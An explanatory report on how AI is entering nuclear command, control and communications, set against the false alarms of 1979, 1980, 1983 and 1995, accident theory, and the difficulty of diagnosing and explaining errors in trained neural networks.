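# Explainability gaps and accidents in AI-enabled nuclear command, control and communications

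## What nuclear command systems do and where AI is entering them

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of sensors, computers, links, procedures and people that connects a state's leaders to its nuclear forces. Governments use it to detect an attack, decide on a response and pass orders to missile crews, submarines and bombers. Armed forces have automated parts of this network since the 1950s. Newer forms of artificial intelligence are now entering NC3 or the military systems around it, and some produce outputs that neither their users nor their builders can explain. A person who has to act on such an output faces an explainability gap, which is the difference between what they must know to accept or reject it and what they can accurately learn from the system in the time available. This gap could contribute to an unintended war in a nuclear crisis, when there are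 only minutes to decide.

### The five functions

The American network is the best documented. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, cites estimates that the network has more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Most of them also serve conventional forces, an overlap that specialists call entanglement.

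American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions, which Shanahan (2025) defines in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information about a state's own forces, possible targets and events abroad, including early warning of a missile attack. Planning produces and revises the plans for using nuclear weapons. Decision-making covers the assessment and consultation that come before a leader chooses. Force direction puts the decision into effect and includes orders to stop an operation or disable a weapon. Force management keeps forces ready from day to day by assigning and training crews and by deploying, maintaining and supplying weapons.

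Nuclear command systems vary between states. Saltini and colleagues describe Russia's as a vast network inherited from the Cold War, with a single decision-maker, much like the American one. China's is simpler and has little old hardware to replace, which makes new technology easier to install. India and Pakistan give the decision to councils chaired by their prime ministers, and they keep command posts close to the political centre, so losing one site could do more damage.

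### One warning, from satellite to head of state

Suppose a missile leaves a silo in Russia, heading for the United States. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes such an attack. Infrared satellites would probably detect the launch first, from the heat of the rocket's exhaust. They relay their data to processing centres, where software compares the signal with preset thresholds. The software calculates each incoming weapon's trajectory, likely point of impact and time remaining. Analysts check the result, but they have so little time that they leave most of the calculation to the software.

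The next sensors are large radars at Clear in Alaska, Pituffik in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain, which cover the shortest flight paths, over the polar regions. A radar sends out radio waves and measures what returns, so something that deceives a heat sensor should not deceive a radar in the same way. In 1983, for example, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for missiles, but a radar would have had nothing to track. This is the reasoning behind dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles must confirm a missile warning.

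Accounts of the rule differ slightly. Saltini and colleagues write that in the United States an alert goes out only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat, whereas Hays thinks a satellite indication alone might be enough to wake the president. Both can be right if the rule governs when officials treat an attack as confirmed but lets them start telephoning earlier. Either way, the rule delays confirmation, because a ground radar cannot confirm anything until the missile has climbed above its horizon. The rule also works only if the two streams of evidence stay separate. Hays requires that software for merging sensor data preserve the corroboration between independent sensors, but this becomes harder to check as the merging grows more complicated.

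The warning goes to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, which convenes officials in a series of scripted conferences over secure lines. The first conferences assess the warning data. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, officials move to a missile attack conference to confirm the details and coordinate a response. The participants include the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces.

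A military aide who accompanies the president carries the war plans and communications equipment in a briefcase. The president proves their identity with codes from a card, then selects a prepared option or one that Strategic Command's planners have adapted to the crisis. The command center encodes the order as a short emergency action message and transmits it by several routes at once, including satellite links and very-low-frequency radio, which penetrates seawater to reach submerged submarines. Crews compare the message with sealed codes they already hold, and two people must act together to carry it out. Crews can still turn bombers back after that, but not missiles.

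All of this has to fit inside the missile's flight. Hays puts the warning time at as little as 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and at only minutes for missiles from nearby submarines, regional missiles or hypersonic weapons. Hays does not divide the total among the steps, and a fixed division would mean little, since it would change with the launch point and with how clear the first signals were. What can be said is that the leader gets the remainder:

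time to decide = warning time − (detection + confirmation + conference + transmission and launch)

Subtracting the steps in brackets from the warning time leaves disproportionately little time for a decision when a missile's flight is short. If those steps took ten minutes in total (an invented figure), a 30-minute warning would leave 20 minutes to decide and a 15-minute warning would leave five, so halving the warning would cut the decision time by three quarters. Planners want faster assessment because each minute saved on these steps gives the president another minute to decide, provided nobody uses it to move the deadline forward.

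The leader faces a deadline only if they want to fire before the incoming warheads land. Launch under attack, or launch on warning, is a retaliatory strike that begins after officials judge a warning valid and before impact. Hays calls this option launch on tactical warning and reserves "launch under attack" for a response after the first detonations. Launching before impact lets a state use missiles in fixed silos that may not survive the attack, but since nothing has yet exploded, the whole decision rests on sensors and the software that interprets them. A third option is to ride out the attack and retaliate afterwards with submarines and whatever else survives. American plans contain elements of all three, and Washington deliberately does not disclose which it would favour. A state that could rely entirely on riding out an attack could wait for physical proof, so a false alarm would be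 far less dangerous to it.

### Always and never

Nuclear command systems must ensure that nuclear weapons can always be used exactly as ordered and are never used without a valid order. Hays uses the technical terms "positive control" for the first requirement and "negative control" for the second. In the United States, a valid order must come from the president.

The demands conflict. Spare command aircraft, duplicate radio links and crews trained to act at once help an order get through, while codes, sealed authenticators and the two-person rule slow it down. Most American weapons also carry permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent arming without the right code. Hays notes that their designers meant them to add friction and so leave time for human oversight. Anyone making the network faster or more automatic therefore has to account for the effect on these safeguards.

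Neither positive nor negative control ensures that a warning is true. Suppose the sensors report an attack that is not happening, officials believe the report, and the president orders retaliation. The order is valid and the forces carry it out exactly, so both kinds of control have worked, but the result is still an accidental nuclear war. Locks and codes protect against a launch without a valid order, but not against a valid order based on false information. Most proposals for AI in nuclear command concern the information that informs such orders (sensing, merging, summarising and suggesting).

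### Three kinds of AI

In this literature, "AI" can mean anything from a 1960s radar filter to a chatbot, which causes much of the confusion about what is already in service. The useful way to classify these systems is by how they produce their outputs.

The oldest kind of AI applies rules written by hand. A specialist might specify, for instance, that a heat source brighter than a certain value and moving along a ballistic path should trigger an alert. Expert systems combine many such rules, drawn from human specialists, with a program that works through them. When the output is wrong, an investigator can in principle find the rule responsible. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that missile early-warning systems rely on rule-based AI to identify a launch and its trajectory before people validate the result. They add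 that security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. Hays traces rule-based systems from the SAGE air-defence computers of the 1950s to the infrared satellites of the 1970s, which automatically picked out missile plumes from background clutter.

A trained neural network contains no such list of conditions. It consists of many small units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numerical weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function: y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). During training, a program adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a large set of examples. The network may then recognise missile plumes very well, but what it has learned is stored in thousands or millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a statement that a person could read and dispute. A trained network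 with fixed weights is normally deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, but it lacks a set of steps that a person can follow. Mishra and Reiner's use of "deterministic" to distinguish rule-based systems from others can therefore mislead.

Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next fragment of a word. They write by repeating that prediction, usually with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. They can handle open-ended requests that the other kinds of AI cannot, such as summarising fifty intelligence reports or drafting options for a commander.

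The table below sorts the uses that Saltini and colleagues, Mishra and Reiner, Hays and Shanahan describe. They often write "AI" without specifying which kind, so the split between the second and third columns is based partly on the nature of the task.

| Function | Conventional, pre-programmed software (in service) | Trained neural networks (mostly proposed) | Large language models (proposed, or a source of concern) |
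|---|---|---|---|
| Situation monitoring | Launch detection, trajectory calculation, alert thresholds | Merging data from many sensors; telling warheads from decoys | Summaries and intelligence analysis that reach nuclear staffs indirectly |
| Planning | Strike planning with fixed flight profiles | Continuous re-ranking of targets and options as intelligence changes | Problem scoping and drafting of courses of action |
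| Decision-making | Display of prepared options and their consequences | Forecasts of how an adversary might react | Plain-language questions to command software |
| Force direction | Composition of authenticated messages after a human decision | Detecting jamming and rerouting messages; spotting anomalies in authentication | None described |
| Force management | Automatic reports on the readiness of forces | Predicting equipment failures | Research at nuclear weapons laboratories |

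The consequences of a wrong output would differ greatly across these rows. Wrongly predicting that an antenna will fail leads to an unnecessary maintenance visit, while misclassifying an object over the Arctic feeds an error directly into the 15-minute sequence.

### How far integration has gone

Published assessments seem to contradict one another because they appear to define AI differently. Mishra and Reiner, who count hand-written rules as AI, say that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, found no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear-armed state intends to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. His finding makes sense only if it concerns newer, trained systems. He considers indirect integration all but certain, with AI entering intelligence, surveillance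 or conventional command systems whose products then reach nuclear decision-makers.

In the United States, the clearest documented case of newer software used close to early warning is Pathfinder, at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack on North America. NORAD's data used to sit in separate systems, so no one could see all of it together. Pathfinder merges information from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, and Mishra and Reiner report that operators can now assess threats faster. That finding doesn't show how often the merged picture is wrong, and confirming a missile warning takes much more than a shared picture. Hays reports that the Missile Defense Agency has also experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings.

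Official statements about AI in nuclear command have gone further than its documented use. The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention AI. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", while keeping a human in the loop (quoted in Saalman 2026, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute). He also referred to bridging "the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", which suggests that adoption still lay mostly ahead. Ten months after Cotton's testimony, Hays wrote that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision nodes of NC3.

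By mid-2026, integrating AI into nuclear operations had, if anything, become a lower priority at the Pentagon. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged in June that it was "clearly taking a back seat". Some work continued, such as AI for NC3 cybersecurity, but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI to support intelligence analysis and operational planning in Iran. This is reassuring about launch procedures but less so about AI's indirect influence, because intelligence analysis is one of the areas from which Shanahan expects machine-made errors to reach nuclear assessments unnoticed.

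Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI is already under way, but their evidence does not fully support this conclusion. Part of it is that OpenAI and Anthropic have arrangements with the US nuclear weapons laboratories to test language models, including on nuclear questions. However, these laboratories design and maintain warheads and do not run the warning and command network. Saltini and colleagues also cite a Navy data link that they expect to incorporate AI, although they acknowledge that the manufacturer's description does not mention AI. Saalman reports that the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center lists uses of AI in systems that include the president's voice conferencing, but only as potential uses. There is better evidence for more modest uses, such as drones that inspect the surfaces of B-52 bombers for maintenance crews.

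AI is more likely to enter nuclear command through the replacement of old equipment, which could happen without anyone explicitly deciding to put it there. The present warning satellites went through a strict certification process meant to show that they perform exactly as intended. The Pentagon is now adding larger numbers of cheaper satellites in several orbits, some of which may contribute to nuclear warning without that certification. Hays asks how officials should weigh the lower-quality data from these satellites, and how anyone can guarantee reliability once AI tools help merge it. The volume and uneven quality of the data are reasons to use such tools.

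China publishes much less about its command network. According to a study that Saalman cites, a nuclear order would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units. A government white paper of November 2025 lists strategic early warning and rapid response among the capabilities China is building. Most of the documented Chinese AI work that Saalman found is in areas adjacent to the nuclear system. It includes research since 2015 on deep learning for recognising targets and combining radar data, a reported project to predict the paths of hypersonic gliders, and an AI-equipped satellite that tracked an American aircraft carrier in 2022. The armed forces also use the DeepSeek language model for non-combat support. The evidence for AI in particular nuclear missiles is weaker. Saalman calls the DF-27 missile a prime candidate for AI enhancement because its glider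 would benefit, but no source shows that China has installed AI on it.

The public record on India is thinner still. In July 2022 the Department of Defence Production published a list of the armed forces' AI applications, which does not contain the word "nuclear". Saalman reports that Indian envoys to the United Nations have refused to discuss the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. In February 2025 the director of an Indian missile laboratory said that it uses AI to streamline production, including of the nuclear-capable Agni missiles. India's Rafale aircraft, which have conventional as well as nuclear roles, carry a processor that speeds up the handling of reconnaissance images. Neither example shows that India uses AI in nuclear warning or command.

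There is little to report about Russia, Britain and France beyond Shanahan's general finding, which covers every nuclear-armed state. Russia has Perimeter, a Cold War system for automated retaliation, but we can't infer from it whether or how Russia uses trained networks today. Hays advises American planners to expect increasingly sophisticated AI in Russian and Chinese NC3, but this is a forecast. Britain and France have joined the United States in pledging human control over nuclear use. The pledge does not describe the software either country runs.

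Secrecy limits all of these findings. The American rules for certifying NC3 systems are classified, as are the details of the laboratories' work with AI companies, and Saltini and colleagues say they had to infer where AI sits in the NC3 network. An outsider cannot establish whether the output of a trained neural network already reaches a missile attack conference, how often such a model errs, or whether two supposedly independent warnings have passed through the same software. A lack of evidence carries some weight in the United States, where commanders testify in public and auditors publish reports, but very little in Russia or China. Shanahan warns that even nuclear decision-makers may not know when AI in the systems next to NC3 has shaped what they see.

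## What counts as an accident, and what past false alarms show

An accident in a warning or command system is a failure that nobody intended. The system might report an attack that isn't happening, miss a real one, or pass on an order that no authorised person meant to give. The cause can be a broken part, a software flaw, an operator's mistake or several of these together. A false alarm counts as an accident even if it does no damage, since the same fault could do great damage in other circumstances.

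Sabotage, such as feeding false data into a radar link, can have the same effects as an accident, but it is deliberate. So is unauthorised use, in which a person with access to a weapon fires it without permission. A sound decision can also turn out badly without any accident. If officers correctly detect a missile test and put bombers on alert as a precaution, and this alarms the other side, the warning system has worked and the harm comes from how people responded.

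In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles near the Kuril Islands for training. American officers held an emergency conference because one missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), a report to the White House. This was not an accident, because the sensors had detected real missiles and the officers responded sensibly to ambiguous evidence. Sabotage is harder to distinguish from an accident, because a corrupted message looks the same on a screen whether a faulty chip or an intruder produced it. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate inquiry, asked whether crews could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first.

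Four false alarms dominate the literature. Declassified documents and official inquiries cover the American ones of 1979 and 1980 in detail. Accounts of the Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Russian one of 1995 rely largely on recollections and press reports, so they deserve less confidence.

### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a mass Soviet missile attack, as did screens at the Pentagon's command center and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. The attack data came from a test scenario. In a secret memo to President Carter, which the White House aide William Odom forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately recognise the attack as spurious and properly began alerting others.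 Ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war also took off, without the president aboard, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents.

Some sensors sent data directly to SAC and the Pentagon as well as to NORAD, which gave the officers reason to doubt the display. Within a minute, Brown reported, they had noticed details that could not have occurred in a real mass attack. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars were working normally and tracking none, and the infrared satellites had detected no launches. Officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes and never convened the conference that would have included the president.

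Popular accounts differ on almost every detail. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told Carter in a secret memo, written within two weeks of the false alarm, that nobody had ordered an increased alert for any US nuclear forces. He had an interest in sounding reassuring, but the memo is still better evidence than a summary from decades later. The conflict over timing is harder to resolve. According to a headline on a later document release by the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the first warning that an "attack was underway", but Brown claimed that officers had dismissed the warning within six minutes.

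The best-known story about the November alarm is probably misdated. Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. But the political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the fullest study of these incidents, puts the start of the alarm at 8:50 a.m. in Colorado, which was mid-morning in Washington. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) documents a night call five weeks earlier, on 3 October 1979, when the Pentagon rang Odom about a single missile that a radar had reported off Oregon. Another alarm came in the middle of the night in June 1980. Gates may have merged several incidents.

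According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation crossed into the live display. The Archive calls newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape a distortion. How the simulation reached the live display remained unknown. In March 1980 NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his investigators could not replicate the precise failure after four months of tests. He left open whether human error, computer error or both had caused it.

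Whatever the answer, the remedy was to stop running simulated attacks on the live computers. The Air Force built a separate site for testing software, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. NORAD had asked for a separate test machine before the accident, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds.

Until the site opened, NORAD relied on procedure. Brown assured Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer without coordination and warning had made a repeat impossible. Four months later, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), test data passed as real twice in two days. On 5 March a radar computer in California matched a simulated target to a real one, and the next day an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Staff spotted both errors at once because they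 knew that tests were running. Neither error had the same cause as the November one, and Brown's rule had closed only one of the routes by which false data could reach the screens.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent a message to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 28 May 1980 some of those zeros changed, and SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. A reserve command post in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. Nobody acted on these numbers, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

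The serious alarm began on 3 June at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later the number rose. SAC called NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, as his instructions required on any indication of an attack. The screen then cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed aboard. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 more missiles, and six minutes after that the Pentagon's showed 200. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, adds that 220 land-based missiles then appeared on the display as already landed.

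Hart and Goldwater found three reasons why every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers when they should all have had the same data.

Even so, the alarm lasted 33 minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer raised the conference to a higher level to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, according to Hart and Goldwater. But the higher-level conference itself triggered precautions. According to *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD chronology (Budura, 1980), NORAD assessed the data as false about eleven minutes before the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. Near Washington, the president's command aircraft taxied into position for take-off and held there, according to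 a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated.

Investigators did not yet know the cause. In *Missile Warning Incident*, Brzezinski (1980) told Carter that the "mysteries" of this and earlier incidents had led the Pentagon to order a review of the whole system. NORAD installed a software trap to catch the error and put its computers back in the same configuration to reproduce it. On the afternoon of 6 June the error returned. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six, and the reserve post's showed 2,020. The trap did not stop the false data, and SAC's crews started their engines again. SAC took 17 minutes to stand down from the alert, which the search for the fault may well have caused.

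The repeated failures helped engineers narrow the search, because all three incidents involved the same channel of the computer system. The false numbers never appeared on NORAD's own missile warning screen, which received its data by another route, so the fault had to be in the equipment that prepared messages for the other posts. Engineers identified a 46-cent integrated circuit in this equipment that seemed to be turning zeros into twos at random. Several laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins, and a contractor concluded that the chip was the cause.

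The suspect chip is the most probable cause, but the engineers never demonstrated this conclusively, and the proof is weaker than the usual account suggests. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again in tests, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Stray twos also do not explain how one screen came to show six missiles and another 9,000.

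As in 1979, the repairs did not depend on certainty about the cause. NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. It added programs to check that each outgoing message matched what had entered the message system. It also added a screen that showed its staff what they were sending, which they previously had no way of knowing. The line-check message no longer looked like an attack warning. SAC's duty officer received new instructions to compare NORAD's data with direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. GAO blamed the missing software checks as well as the component. Five years later, GAO found that the fixes had addressed the known problems but false events still occurred.

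### The Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

The Soviet alarm came when the leadership feared an attack. In March 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told officers in a secret talk that tension was at its most acute since the Second World War, and announced RYaN, an intelligence operation to look for preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018) published the text of the talk from Ukrainian files. By September 1983 Andropov led the country, and a Soviet fighter had just shot down a Korean airliner.

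Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, thought it unlikely that the United States would start a war with only five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and relatively untested (Messmer 2025, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*). Within minutes he concluded that the alarm was false, but he later called this a fifty-fifty guess and said he was sure only after more than twenty minutes had passed and nothing had landed. The satellites had detected sunlit clouds.

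No official Soviet inquiry is available to check this account against. A retired general made the story public in the 1990s, and most of the detail comes from interviews with Petrov. Messmer writes that Petrov did not report an attack, saved the world and received a reprimand for breaking protocol. Petrov said that he did telephone his superiors, to report a false alarm, and that he was reprimanded for an incomplete logbook. He also had no authority to launch anything. Other officers, and finally Andropov, would have had to act on a warning that no radar had confirmed. Petrov's judgement probably spared them a dangerous decision, but we cannot know what they would have decided.

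On 25 January 1995, Russian radars picked up a large rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It was a research rocket built to study the northern lights, although Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) calls it a weather rocket. To the Russians it looked like the start of an American attack, perhaps a single missile from a submarine. President Boris Yeltsin said the launch led him to activate Russia's mobile nuclear command system. Russian officers determined within minutes that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

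The radars had correctly detected a real object. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews, so the cause of the false alarm was easy to find. It is much less clear how close the incident came to disaster, because the main evidence is Yeltsin's own remark to the press. Geoffrey Forden, a physicist who studied Russia's warning system, argued in 2001 that, at the time of the incident, its satellites could still show that no missiles had left American silos. If so, Russian officers had a strong reason within a few minutes to doubt that an attack was under way.

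### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow began work on a theory of such failures after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow argued that systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling will eventually have serious accidents, however carefully people run them. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time. Tight coupling means that each step follows quickly from the one before, with little slack in which to stop or improvise. In such systems, small failures combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they arise from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

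Complexity and coupling also call for opposite kinds of management. People on the spot must use their judgement when faults combine in unforeseen ways, but must follow a prepared procedure without debate when events move fast. Hart and Goldwater encountered this problem, though they didn't describe it in Perrow's terms. They thought checklists were essential under the pressure of a real attack, but doubted that anyone could write one for every possible scenario.

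Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, drew more hopeful conclusions from organisations that did dangerous work with very few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Their work, which became known as high-reliability theory, credits these organisations' safety to leaders who put safety first, backups for people and equipment, constant training, authority for junior staff to act when they see a problem, and a habit of learning from mistakes.

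Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear operations. He regarded these as a hard test for Perrow's theory, since nuclear forces had money, discipline and an obvious reason to avoid mistakes. High-reliability theory predicted that backups would catch errors and organisations would learn from them, while Perrow's theory predicted that backups would sometimes cause trouble and that the learning would be partial. Sagan examined the alerts of the Cuban missile crisis, the crash of a nuclear-armed bomber in Greenland in 1968, and the false warnings of 1979 and 1980.

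An accident much like the one in 1979 happened during the Cuban missile crisis. On 28 October 1962 a radar station in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Its operators had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they mistook the combination for a real missile. In 1979 NORAD was still running simulated attacks on live equipment. The bomber that crashed in Greenland had been circling near the early-warning radar at Thule (now Pituffik) so that its crew could check whether the base had been attacked if contact was lost. If the bomber had crashed on the base, that might have looked like an attack.

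Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. The June 1980 alarms fit this conclusion well: the message that set them off was meant to make the system more dependable, and the conference that should have ended the first alarm led to an aircraft taking off. Sagan also thought that officials learned too little because they blamed a cheap chip or a careless operator when the system's design was at fault. Officials' private papers show some of this. When the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained about the 1979 alarm, Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the message as "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote that false alerts were not rare and that complacency about them disturbed him.

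High-reliability theorists can point out that direct sensor feeds, a form of backup, gave officers good reason to reject the false warnings in both years, and that no president had to be asked for a decision. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. Sagan replies that timing helped, and that officers might have been much jumpier if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile launches or a political crisis. Such a coincidence was plausible, since little more than a week separated the test-data errors of March 1980 from the launches near the Kuril Islands.

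Neither theory gives the probability of an accident. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected in 1999 that Perrow had not defined complexity and coupling precisely enough for anyone to measure them. Perrow's theory also predicts that an accident will happen eventually, so a decade without one does little to refute it. The theory is more useful for finding weak points in a design than for estimating how often the design will fail.

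Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, applied the theory to AI in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018). He argued that even narrow AI applications often belong to networks that are opaque, tightly coupled and exposed to competition, so errors can cascade before people detect or contain them. In a 2019 article on arms control, he concluded that assurances of "meaningful human control" over military AI are therefore largely inadequate. Paul Scharre had already used Perrow's ideas to analyse autonomous weapons, including the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

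Maas adds a source of complexity that Perrow did not have in mind, a component whose workings are obscure even to its builders. Coupling, by contrast, depends on what an organisation does with the component's output. A network that sorts satellite images for analysts to read the next day leaves plenty of slack. The same network becomes part of a tightly coupled system if its output triggers an alert within two minutes, as SAC's display did in 1980.

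### Diagnosing a fault in a trained network

If a trained neural network had produced one of these false alarms, officers could still have discovered the error by checking sensor data that did not pass through the network, but they might have found it harder to suspect one. In June 1980 the numbers were suspicious because they jumped about absurdly and differed between command posts. In November 1979 the false data came from a realistic scenario, so NORAD's staff could not dismiss them at first sight. A network's mistakes are more likely to resemble the 1979 data, because it is trained to produce outputs that look like correct ones. If one network also supplied the same merged picture to every command post, the posts' data would no longer conflict.

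Locating the faulty component would be about as easy as before. Engineers could run the same sensor data through a different program and compare the results, much as NORAD's investigators narrowed the fault to one channel. Finding which input caused the error would take longer in a network that merges many inputs. With 300 sources, roughly the number that feed NORAD's Pathfinder, engineers could remove each in turn and rerun the network 300 times. If the error came from a combination of two sources, they would have 300 × 299 ÷ 2 = 44,850 pairs to try. A computer might test them all in an afternoon, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of sources in each.

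An error could be easier to reproduce in a neural network than in a faulty chip. A network with fixed weights is normally deterministic, so engineers who have saved the exact inputs and settings can usually reproduce the error. Hartinger's investigators could not do this after four months of tests, and the suspect chip would not fail again on demand. Messmer's warning that a neural network's decisions cannot necessarily be replicated applies if the network keeps learning while in service, if it adds randomness that nobody records, or if the operators discard the inputs.

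With a trained network, explaining the error is the hardest part. Once engineers suspected the chip, they could describe how a circuit put a two where a zero belonged and the receiving computer read the result as a number of missiles. From that mechanism, they could also predict which other messages the fault could corrupt. A network can give a false alarm even when every part works and every multiplication is correct. Engineers can test it by altering the input. If a network had made the 1983 mistake, they might remove the sunlit cloud from the image and see the alarm disappear. They would then know that the cloud had triggered this alarm, but not which other scenes would trigger one.

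The repair is harder for the same reason. A technician can replace a bad chip without changing the rest of the machine. To correct a network, engineers usually train it further on examples of the mistake, which changes weights it also uses for everything else. They then have to retest it on cases it used to get right, and real missile attacks are not available as test cases.

Most of the remedies of 1979 and 1980 would still work, because they did not require anyone to understand the fault. Whatever the software, engineers can keep tests away from live systems, give officers direct sensor data and hold a different backup in reserve. The check on outgoing messages is an important exception. In 1980 a simple program could compare the message leaving the multiplexer with the data going in, because the two should have matched. When a neural network judges whether a faint heat source is a missile,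 there is no known correct answer to compare its output with.

Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, suggests that AI could help by spotting unusual sensor readings that point to faulty equipment. This would not have caught the June 1980 fault, because the sensors were working properly and the error arose after their data had left NORAD's main computers. A tool that compared the command posts' displays with the sensor data might have caught it, although ordinary software could also do this.

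Engineers did not fully understand the machines that preceded opaque networks, either. By 1981 NORAD's system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. Investigations of false alarms could yield little, as happened after the radar alarm that led to Odom's call in October 1979. Two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that there was no sign of a malfunction, that a falling Soviet space object looked less and less likely as the cause, and that the reason might never be known. A year later Hart and Goldwater listed the cause as a falling rocket body, without qualification. New evidence may have turned up, or the earlier doubt may have been omitted.

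The Air Force eventually replaced that radar with a newer type, which removed any unexplained fault. Replacing a neural network may not be as effective, because a new one trained on the same data may learn the same mistake.

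## What it means for an AI component to be unexplainable

Engineers can find and reproduce a neural network's error even when they can't explain why the network made it. Policy papers call such a component opaque, unexplainable or a black box, and many use those terms as if they also meant unpredictable and unreliable. These are separate problems. Testing helps with some of them, training or better contracts help with others, and a few have no known remedy.

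### Five properties that policy papers run together

In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a study for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Marijan (2025) finds that governments use "transparency" in incompatible ways. Some mean telling other states how they test their systems, while others mean only that their own commanders should understand the equipment. The literature Marijan reviews also groups explainability, interpretability, predictability and reliability under transparency.

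A design is transparent if the people concerned can inspect its code, training data, weights and test results. A model is interpretable if a person can follow its own steps from input to output, as with a short list of rules. It is explainable to the degree that someone can give the reasons for an output in a form a person can understand and check, either by reading the model itself or by analysing it afterwards. A system is predictable if people can tell in advance what it will do with a given input, and reliable if it does its job correctly at a known, high rate under stated conditions. Other writers define these terms differently. Marijan, for example, ties interpretability to the operator's understanding and explainability to a technical account of how the system reaches its outputs.

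A system can have one of these properties and lack another:

- **Transparent but not interpretable.** The makers of the OLMo language models have published the data, the code and the weights, but nobody can read the reason for an answer off billions of numbers.
- **Interpretable but not reliable.** Anyone can follow a rule that raises an alarm for every heat source above a set brightness, and sunlit clouds will set it off.
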